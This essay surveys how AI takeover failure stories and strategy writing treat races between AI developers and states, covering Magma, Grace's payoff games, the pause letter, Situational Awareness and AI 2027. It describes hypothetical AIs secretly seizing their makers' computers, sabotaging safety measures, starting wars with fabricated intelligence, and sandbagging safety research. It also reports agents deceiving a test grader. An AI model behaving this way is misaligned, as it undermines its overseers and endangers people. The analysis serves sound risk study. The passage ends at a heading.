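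Another reader thought that racing would change Alex itself. A company in a hurry would choose training it could finish quickly, and so would mostly reward quick results. Alex would then probably be more short-sighted than the people running Magma, and so less suited to a coup that requires patience. The same reader acknowledged that Magma might make Alex more far-sighted by penalising old misbehaviour, since Alex would then have to consider what people might discover years later. Cotra also assumes that Magma deliberately teaches long-range planning. Still, the objection shows that racing forward wouldn't necessarily produce a far-sighted Alex.

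### Karnofsky gives Magma a lead

Cotra said that her manager, Holden Karnofsky, would drop the pessimistic premises in later posts and ask what could be done. He used an approach he called nearcasting, which *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* defines as answering strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky reuses Magma and specifies its position in the race. The company has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year, using Cotra's training method. It also has between six months and two years before there is much chance of someone else deploying such a system.

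Magma may cause the catastrophe itself if it deploys Alex too soon, but a less careful developer may cause it if Magma waits too long. Karnofsky suggests several uses for the months in between. Magma could make its rewards more accurate, so that it rewards deceit less often. It could look for unusual situations in which the model misbehaves, and develop tools for reading what goes on inside it. It could use AI systems with deliberately limited abilities to check the work of stronger ones, or have systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. It could also run intensive tests at random times, for instance by giving a model an apparent chance to seize control of a simulated environment.

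The longer Magma's lead, the more it can reduce the risk before deploying. Suppose, for illustration, that Alex has a 40 per cent chance of causing a takeover if Magma deploys it today, and that every six months of safety work halves this risk. With a six-month lead, Magma can reduce the risk to 20 per cent and still deploy first. With a two-year lead, it can reduce the risk to 2.5 per cent. In Cotra's original story, Magma takes no special precautions, so the risk would stay at 40 per cent however long its lead.

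But Magma's lead makes the world safer only if it changes what the rival does. Suppose that Magma deploys a system with a 20 per cent risk of takeover, and a careless rival later deploys one with the full 40 per cent risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if Magma had built nothing.

*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky's companion post, deals with this difficulty. Once Magma has systems it can trust, it uses them partly to stop other developers from deploying dangerous ones, or to defend against those already loose. The post also gives a role to the IAIA, an imagined international agency for AI, so Magma doesn't have to do this alone. The agency is a large addition to Cotra's story, where nobody could tell a second company to wait.

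In his December 2022 essay *Racing Through a Minefield*, Karnofsky illustrated the same dilemma with several players crossing a minefield. Each hopes to get ahead, but anyone who steps on a mine may kill them all. A player who goes slowly may let someone reckless take the lead, but hurrying to prevent that is reckless too. Karnofsky's remedies include finding a safe path, warning others where the mines are, and agreeing to slow down. Careful players can also keep their methods secret from careless ones, watch for people about to step on a mine, and use safe AI systems for protection.

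Some of these remedies conflict. Publishing safety research helps a company's rivals avoid mines, but keeping its most powerful techniques secret may make them suspicious and more determined to catch up. In the minefield image, the players can also influence the speed of the race. In Cotra's premise Magma's speed is fixed, and in the 2013 model of competing teams each team can choose how carefully to move but cannot propose that everyone slow down.

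Much of this depends on Magma having a lead of six months to two years. Karnofsky assumed that figure so that he could ask what Magma should do, much as Cotra assumed there would be no pause. If the real lead is a few weeks, Magma won't have time for most of the steps he suggests it take alone, and the agency and the agreements become more important.

### Clymer's Magma: race first, then stop

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, reused Cotra's fictional company in his January 2025 essay *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*. His Magma is a responsible developer whose sole aim is to reduce risk to the country or the world, which he admits may be an optimistic assumption about an AI company. Clymer advises even this developer to build more powerful systems aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research and development.

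Until then, its safety staff should mostly prepare by telling others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building security strong enough to stop thieves from stealing the models. Clymer expects that AI systems will eventually be able to do far more safety research than people can do beforehand, so the company gains more from preparing to use them than from trying to solve everything early.

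Once AI is speeding up the work, Magma no longer prioritizes keeping up with the frontier and instead tries to reach one of three outcomes. It might develop AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research from its human staff, or it might help bring about a long pause that also binds other developers. If it can achieve neither, Clymer thinks it should give up developing frontier AI, which he calls self-destruction.

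Clymer's Magma and Cotra's would look almost identical from outside for years, because both would be training the strongest models they could. They would differ in what they had prepared and in whether they changed course when the time came. This makes Clymer's plan hard to trust. A company that only wants to win could publish the same plan, and even a sincere one would have to abandon its habits when its lead was most valuable. The essay explains what Magma should do if it wants only to reduce risk, but investors, staff and governments would press it to pursue other goals too.

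### Cotra's later view of the race

Cotra has since sounded less hopeful about that change of course. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, she noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems to help make later systems safe. When Wiblin asked what would most likely make this plan fail, she answered that the companies probably wouldn't move enough of their AI systems from improving AI to making it safe, because competitors would put them under "tremendous pressure" to stay ahead. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

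Cotra considered this more likely than failure caused by misaligned AI systems sabotaging the work. In the Magma story, she had assumed continued racing between companies in order to concentrate on misalignment. By the time of this interview, competition was central to her forecast of what would go wrong.

Her estimate of the lead had also become much shorter than Karnofsky's. She expected that when AI first began to automate AI research, the top few companies would be within a month of each other, since none seemed well protected from competition. In the invented example above, a month of safety work would reduce Magma's risk only from 40 per cent to about 36 per cent. She was less sure what would happen afterwards. If each advance speeds up the next, the first company to reach a milestone may keep extending its lead, and a company with a big lead would have good reason to keep its best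 systems secret.

Wiblin suggested that the companies sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra thought such a contract would raise antitrust problems. A government could impose the same rule, but it would have to decide what counted as safety research and send auditors who could tell the difference. She didn't think regulators had that expertise.

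Cotra still thought coordination was possible. A company that slowed down alone could be overtaken, but a clear public alarm six to eighteen months before AI became vastly superhuman might give everyone a chance to act together. Ideally, a one-year transition would be stretched to ten or twenty years. She preferred a gradual advance to a full stop, because a long pause might end in a sudden jump.

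By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. That year she joined an investigation into real AI agents that had behaved rather like Alex. The agents were OpenAI's, and they had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Ajeya Cotra – Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, she said that AI companies have "an intense incentive" to reach the market slightly before a competitor, but that customers, the public and governments don't care about that small difference. Because these groups have less reason to hurry, she wanted them to know more about what was happening inside the companies.

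In the same interview, Cotra said people in Washington sometimes ask her why companies don't just punish a model that misbehaves, as Magma does after the failed coup. She called this approach very dangerous. She would prefer companies to remove the training tasks that reward cheating and to check their training far more carefully, but AI development is already so fast that they cut corners.

She also thought the break-in might be the clearest warning shot anyone would get. The agents worked hard to deceive the program that scored their test, but seemed uninterested in hiding from people. Later systems may pay more attention to who is watching and leave less evidence for investigators. Unlike Magma, OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but it was reacting to an unusually visible incident.

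## 2022–2023: the argument that AI developers can choose not to race

Cotra's story assumes that Magma would never pause. Five months after it appeared, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that real developers can choose to slow down. Grace noticed that people who feared extinction from AI would spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down as too ambitious. She thought slowing down was probably a good idea, and was more confident that people had ruled it out without thinking about it properly.

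Grace considered many measures besides a worldwide halt. Funders could move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones, AI companies could agree beforehand on when they would pause, and governments could limit the supply of chips. The usual objection was that if the United States or a careful company slowed down, China or a careless company would win. She replied that whether this is a reason to race depends on what the winner gets.

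### Two races with different payoffs

Grace starts with a simple arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit. A player who builds while the other doesn't takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. If both build, neither takes anything. Her rules give these payoffs, with yours first and your rival's second:

| Arms race | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
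| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| You build | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building whatever the rival does. Building yields 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. So both build and end up with −1, though both would have had 0 if neither had built.

Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units, and whoever built loses the extra unit as well. She calls this the suicide race:

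| Suicide race | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| You build | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

In this case, it is always better to hold back, even if your rival doesn't. If the rival builds powerful AI, you are doomed anyway, and building it too only lowers your payoff by another unit. So if you think powerful AI means near-certain death, having a rival gives you no reason to race.

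Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace adds a third game in which any building brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and the arms race payoffs apply if disaster is avoided. Someone who builds alone then expects −1, because building uses up one unit and brings equal chances of winning ten and losing ten. If both build, each expects −6, and a player who holds back while the other builds expects −10. The best choice is now to copy the rival, so two players have no reason to change course whether they trust each other to hold back or expect each other to build.

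### Where the best choice flips

These three games are the same game with different values of p, the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, you expect 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, from building alone, which is negative when p is above 45 per cent. If the rival builds, you expect −1 − 10p from building too. Holding back gives you −10, since you lose ten whether the AI destroys you or the rival wins, so building is better until p reaches 90 per cent.

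The second threshold depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If you would lose V when the rival wins with an AI that works, and would lose C by building, you should build as long as (1 − p)V is greater than C, which means as long as p is below 1 − C/V. If C is one unit, that threshold is 50 per cent when V is two units, 90 per cent when V is ten, and 99 per cent when V is a hundred. Someone who expects permanent tyranny if China wins would therefore race at almost any risk. Grace doubted that foreign values would turn out so much worse than local ones, because any humans with vast intelligence to help them would have a similar chance of creating a good world. Her friends answered that the other side might be more foolish and use AI to make bad values permanent.

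Oddly, the size of the disaster doesn't affect this threshold, because two builders in the game are no more dangerous than one, so you face the same chance of disaster whether or not you join. In the 2013 model of racing teams, by contrast, more competitors usually mean more danger. Suppose that you would lose 100 units from extinction and ten from a rival's victory, and that the rival alone creates a 50 per cent risk of extinction. If joining the race raises that risk above 54 per cent, staying out is the better choice.

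With extinction at 100 units, the first threshold also falls, from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. That estimate would be close to the point where holding back is best if the rival also holds back. All these payoffs are invented, as Grace says of hers, but anyone who claims that a rival forces them to race also relies on assumed payoffs, usually without stating them.

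She also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and each player's safety work partly protects the other. In one example, AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety, and the rival puts everything into speed. If you put everything into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50 per cent to zero, but this is still your best choice because the rival gets half the benefit of your safety work. If risk falls in proportion to safety, the chance of doom drops to 3.5 per cent. This relies on the rival using your work. If the rival ignored it, they would win with the risk still at 7 per cent.

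In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, Grace pointed out that the racers' payoffs may also differ from everyone else's. Most people don't care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers at those companies may care a great deal. In the formula, V is large for them and close to zero for the public. A commercial race can therefore be rational for the people who run the companies but bad for their customers.

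People also race when it isn't in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but getting the biggest horse may not be good for them. A failure story can therefore have a believable race even if its characters have misjudged their own interests. In that case, the race is a mistake that better information might prevent.

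### Technologies that people held back

Grace's other main argument is that people have often given up valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, and that economic pressure is weaker than it seems. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The FDA restrained US companies and researchers without waiting for other countries to do the same. Grace gives most of her examples only a line, but three of them have well-documented histories.

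The first concerns recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous bacteria. Berg had already postponed one of his own. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules the next year. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium, which lasted less than a year and applied to individual scientists, mostly working with public money. Discipline weakened once scientists were competing for a prize. In 1977 a California laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified.

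Human reproductive cloning became a practical worry in 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries have since passed their own bans, although there is still no binding worldwide treaty. These laws restrain scientists and private clinics, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby has ever been born. Editing the genes of embryos is a similar case, but restraint failed there once when, as Grace mentions, someone in China edited babies' genes and went to prison for it. She finds it notable that countries avoid such work without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. But any advantage from cloning would take decades to arrive, so governments have little reason to fear a rival's secret programme.

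Biological weapons are the closest of the three to a race between great powers. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without a promise from the Soviet Union. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

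The United States kept to its decision, while the Soviet Union broke its promise for about two decades. The Americans could accept this risk because they still had nuclear weapons, so a Soviet lead in germ warfare threatened them less than it might have. In the terms of Grace's game, V was small. Someone who expects AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage thinks V is enormous, and will find little reassurance in Nixon's example. Restraint also depends on whether anyone can punish those who cheat. Funders could punish a biologist and courts could punish a clinic, but no authority could punish the Soviet Union.

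Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has since collected more cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers actors who gave up something valuable because of harm that wouldn't fall directly on them. An AI catastrophe would also kill the developer, so a developer who believed in the danger would have a more selfish reason to stop than those actors had.

### Why restraint may be harder with AI

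However, developers may not all believe in the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of disaster at 60 per cent and another at 5 per cent. With Grace's original payoffs, the optimist builds whatever the other does. The pessimist would have held back if the optimist had too, but now does better by building, because 60 is below 90. One confident developer can therefore lead others to build even though they think he is wrong about the danger.

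Grace hopes that good information will solve much of this. She says nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. She acknowledges that irrational people and people with unusual values would remain. Reasonable people who interpret ambiguous evidence differently would also remain, and there are many of them where AI is concerned.

The rewards of AI may also be larger and easier to collect than those of past technologies. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that politicians would find it harder to support strict regulation of AI than of nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Grace cites penicillin as evidence on the other side. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody seriously tried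 to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. But in that case people overlooked the potential rewards, which investors in AI have not done.

Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a better answer to this objection. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and large countries have still not pursued it. But a cooler planet would benefit many countries, so no government could use geoengineering to get ahead of the others as it might with AI.

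In Grace's summary, Scott Alexander worried that safety campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers disaster very likely, did not see a rival as a reason to race, but he thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world perhaps a year later.

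Grace thinks an extra year or two is worth having. Researchers could use the time, governments could change, and public opinion can move very fast, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020. She also doubts that a careful developer's good intentions matter much if its AI would pursue its own goals anyway. That doubt is persuasive if nobody knows how to make AI safe. But if the careful developer would run a 20 per cent risk and the careless one a 40 per cent risk, and whoever finishes first can stop the other, then the careful developer doubles the danger by leaving the race.

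Her better reply about China is that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the Americans turn down such an offer.

Agreements still need some way to detect cheating. People can test whether a child is a clone, but a company can train a model in a data centre that already does other work, and outsiders may not find out until the company releases it. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for years even though it needed factories, test sites and a large staff.

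### The call for a six-month pause

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Like Grace, the organisers cited human cloning as a precedent.

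The letter called for a coordinated pause by all the main developers, not unilateral restraint. The pause was to be public and verifiable, though the letter didn't specify who would verify it. If the companies couldn't arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

A podcast interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to pause AI development. He answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" According to Mollman's *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023), Pichai saw no effective way to pause without governments. His answer fits the game in which the best choice is to copy the rival, though he didn't promise to pause if the others did.

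OpenAI's position was harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the letter in April for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but also said that OpenAI wasn't training a successor to GPT-4. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons and without inspection. A rival could not have distinguished such a pause from an ordinary gap between models. Google was also working on a new system, Gemini, at the time.

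Musk signed the letter and also started a competing AI company. Fortune (2023) reported that he and the manager of his family office had incorporated a company called X.AI in March, the month of the letter, and that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project. It also quoted Reid Hoffman, co-founder of a rival AI company, who said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a pause while speeding up his own effort. Signing put Musk at no disadvantage, since the pause would bind him only if it bound everyone, and a newcomer had the most to gain if the leading companies paused.

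In May 2023, Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many of the signatories had not signed the earlier letter. The new statement did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Grace had guessed that persuading the ten most important laboratory leaders of the danger would bring a decent slowdown. Several of these leaders now said publicly that they took the danger seriously, but their companies continued developing AI.

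By September, work on advanced AI was still "charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). That month Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of the deals described in Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023). Governments had responded more than companies. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) counted a stronger draft of the European AI law and hearings in Congress as progress, though the psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed.

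Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, had by then put his hopes in a summit the British government was preparing, and he thought it essential for China to play a leading part. He told Axios that China already required approval for products such as chatbots, and that this proved a government could slow releases if it wanted to. The letter failed to produce a joint pause, but no leading company tried stopping alone, so there was no test of what would happen to one that did.

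### The same argument for states

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the payoff argument to governments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in every kind of mental work. The two philosophers argue against the view that a powerful state, usually the United States, serves its own interests by hurrying to build AGI first. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps:

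| What a state gets if… | Original dilemma | With greater risks | With a smaller prize | With gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument that AI developers can choose not to race starts with a lower estimate of the payoff when both sides race. A race leaves less time for safety research and creates dangers that such research can't remove. For instance, a country that fears losing might start a war, or the winner might misuse its power. A race also makes safety tests less useful, since there is little point in learning that a system is dangerous if you can't stop developing it.

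The next step in the argument is to lower the payoff for racing alone. The winner might need a very large lead to dominate others, and a rival could prevent that lead by stealing the winner's models or sabotaging its data centres. If AI progress suddenly became very fast, the leader might gain a large lead but would be more likely to lose control of its own systems.

At this point, racing still gives a state the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and agreed rules for testing. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. Grace's game with a 50 per cent chance of disaster has the same structure.

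Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody is ever certain to race, and that a state makes its rival substantially less likely to race by holding back. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival were certain to race whatever happened. They think neither side is racing to AGI yet, though others dispute this. They also think a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too.

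This premise about the rival's response is the weakest part of the argument. The figures in the table are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much a state's restraint would have to influence its rival. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival holds back even if the state races. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and restraint is better if it raises the chance to just over 28 per cent, which seems achievable. But if holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, because the rival would then dominate the world, restraint would have to raise the chance to 76 per cent.

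The history of biological weapons is discouraging for this argument. Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own programme, and assumed the Americans were hiding their work. The United States really had stopped, but the Soviet officials couldn't see that, so it didn't reassure them.

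Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider ways to prevent a race that don't rely on goodwill alone. One is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might gain time, but a state that couldn't sabotage a well-protected data centre might bomb it instead, with a risk of nuclear war, so they are unsure whether to recommend it. They are more confident about agreements with verification. Training the most advanced AI may continue to need large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient methods could make cheating easier to hide and inspections might expose secrets. Penalties would also have to be severe, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcing them. Their premise is therefore much more believable when a state opens its data centres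 to inspectors than when it merely announces that it has stopped.

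## 2024–2025: the US–China race enters the stories, from Situational Awareness to AI 2027

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were arguing against the view that the United States must build AGI before China does, which had become much more prominent since 2024. The failure stories changed at about the same time. Christiano and Kokotajlo both wrote about China in 2021, but neither described a specific Chinese project about to overtake an American one. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a Chinese company is only two months behind, and this small gap is the main argument for keeping a suspect AI in use.

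### Chips and DeepSeek

The US government had been treating AI as a contest between states since at least October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions also gave writers quantities to include in their stories, such as each country's share of the world's computing power and estimates of how much the chip shortage was slowing China down.

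In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching the best reasoning model OpenAI had released, despite the restrictions. Alarmed investors sold shares in the chip designer Nvidia, which lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. At a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025) in June, one member cited DeepSeek as an example of American technology advancing China's AI ambitions, and promoted a bill that would require a way to verify where advanced chips are.

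The same speaker said DeepSeek had used "distilled" American models, meaning that it had trained its own system on their output. If a rival keeps up by copying, its closeness is weak evidence about what would happen if the leader paused, because the rival would then have nothing new to copy and would have to find the next advance itself.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on Superalignment, the company's project for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the coming of such systems. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The essay is an argument and not a story, but *AI 2027* shares many of its premises. Its case for racing has five steps, which appear in the *Summary of Situational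 Awareness* and in Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*:

1. AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. It would then do AI research itself, and vastly superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would follow about a year later.
2. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.
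3. China could still win. It can make adequate chips, and in a decade it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American companies have better algorithms, but their security is so poor that China could steal them, or steal a finished model.
4. A Chinese victory might be permanent. A dictator with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detectors would have little to fear from a coup or a revolt.
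5. The United States and its allies must therefore stay well ahead, which would also make the technology safer.

The last step is the most relevant to failure stories. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously, and expects that the leader may have to slow down at a critical moment, for example by delaying for six months or moving much of its computing power to safety research. A leader two years ahead could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so he expects that it would almost certainly not delay.

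In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind forever. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement with a sudden burst of research, and would suspect the other of planning the same. He wants the United States to win first and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

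The nuclear precedent supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than he suggests, because the United States didn't win the race before writing the rules. American and Soviet negotiators drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, almost twenty years after the first Soviet bomb test.

The second step is also in tension with the fifth. If a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, the leading government will be very reluctant to use those months for safety research. Aschenbrenner shows that a government with a large lead could pause and stay ahead, but he doesn't show that it would choose to. A rival that accepted his view of the stakes would also have a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project, or start a war, before the lead became decisive.

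The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that his narrative makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The essay draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who asked why states in the twentieth century did so little to remove threats to all of humanity. Sears found that governments kept treating such threats as matters of national defence, to be met with military force and deterrence. An official in Beijing who reads that American AI will soon be able to disarm China has a new argument for a Chinese crash programme. This is a good reason to be careful with such claims, though it doesn't show that they are false.

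### Clymer's AI starts a war

In February 2025, soon after his essay about a responsible Magma, Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a failure story in which states have a different role (Clymer, 2025). An AI called U3 becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its makers' computers and sabotages their safety measures. It then spreads around the world, including to rival nations. To weaken human resistance, it fabricates intelligence that leads the major powers into a conventional war. It then releases biological weapons.

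Rival states give U3 more places to run, and it can trick them into fighting each other. The war depends on governments that are ready to believe the worst of each other and can't check what they are told. It doesn't depend on anyone having hurried to finish an AI, because U3 already controls its makers' infrastructure by then. A treaty that slowed AI research but left that distrust in place wouldn't remove this danger. Better communication between the two militaries might reduce it, even if research continued at full speed.

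### AI 2027: how China gets within two months

*AI 2027* combines the race between companies with the race between the US and China. Its main American company is OpenBrain, which Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. In the scenario, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In late 2025 OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and the other American companies.

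For the next year, the American competitors mostly influence what OpenBrain sells. When several of them match its public model in early 2026, it releases a better one, Agent-1. It brings out a version that costs a tenth as much late in the year, when they seem to be catching up again. Meanwhile, OpenBrain uses its systems internally to improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it otherwise could.

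In AI 2027, China commits itself to the AI race in mid-2026. It has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research and has an enormous data centre built at a nuclear power station. By the following summer, DeepCent is using almost all of China's AI computing power.

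China's better coordination can't make up for its shortage of chips, and its weaker models leave it falling behind in algorithms as well. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2. OpenBrain had been working on its defences, but they couldn't stop a determined government. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that about a twentieth of OpenBrain's staff work on security, but that the company mostly blocks measures that would slow research. OpenBrain's hurry to stay ahead of its competitors therefore helps China, the most dangerous of them, to catch up.

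The theft makes both countries more hostile. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The Defense Department also demands security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. During the clearance process, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with the AI safety movement, because it fears they will talk to outsiders. The process, meant to guard against Chinese spies, therefore also removes some of the people most likely to notice danger and object.

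By July the other American companies are releasing systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They know they are losing, so they ask the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, a request they might also have made if they had cared only about safety. It fails because the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing a small version of its latest model, Agent-3. Preliminary results from outside testers, who have had the model for a week, suggest that it could give amateurs effective help with a biological weapon if anyone stole and retrained it.

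In August the White House accepts that AI systems are doing most of the research on their successors. Officials plan for a war over data centres and consider what an arms control treaty might contain, but they prefer to increase the American lead. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and working at half its pace. China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while OpenBrain has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent, so China expects to fall further behind. It approaches American diplomats about a treaty, without success.

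The story doesn't say what China offers in these approaches, who turns it down, or whether anyone in Washington tries to find out if the offer is serious. The rest of the plot depends heavily on them, but they are among the less detailed parts of an otherwise very specific story.

### The decision about Agent-4

By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its predecessor, Agent-3, helps to monitor it and notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks.

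The safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. They want to bring Agent-3 back and have it design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that a pause would give China the lead and control over the future.

This two-month lead is much smaller than the six months to two years that Karnofsky gave Magma, but it matters more than two months would in an ordinary industry. OpenBrain is now improving its algorithms about 50 times as fast as human researchers could, so two months would bring about 100 months, or more than eight years, of ordinary progress. AI 2027 says that development during 2027 could plausibly go five times more slowly. Two months would then bring perhaps 20 months of ordinary progress, which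 is still a lot but much less likely to decide a war.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, Russia, India and Israel join them. The White House, which is also worried about OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 creates a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead.

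The OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make this decision would also lose a great deal of personal power if they slowed the research. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. Even if nobody on the committee is lying about China, people who would benefit from continuing are likely to find the Chinese threat more convincing, and the evidence against their product less convincing, than people with nothing at stake would.

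The story then splits into two branches. China is equally close behind in both, but the committee votes six to four to continue in one and six to four to slow down in the other.

### The race ending

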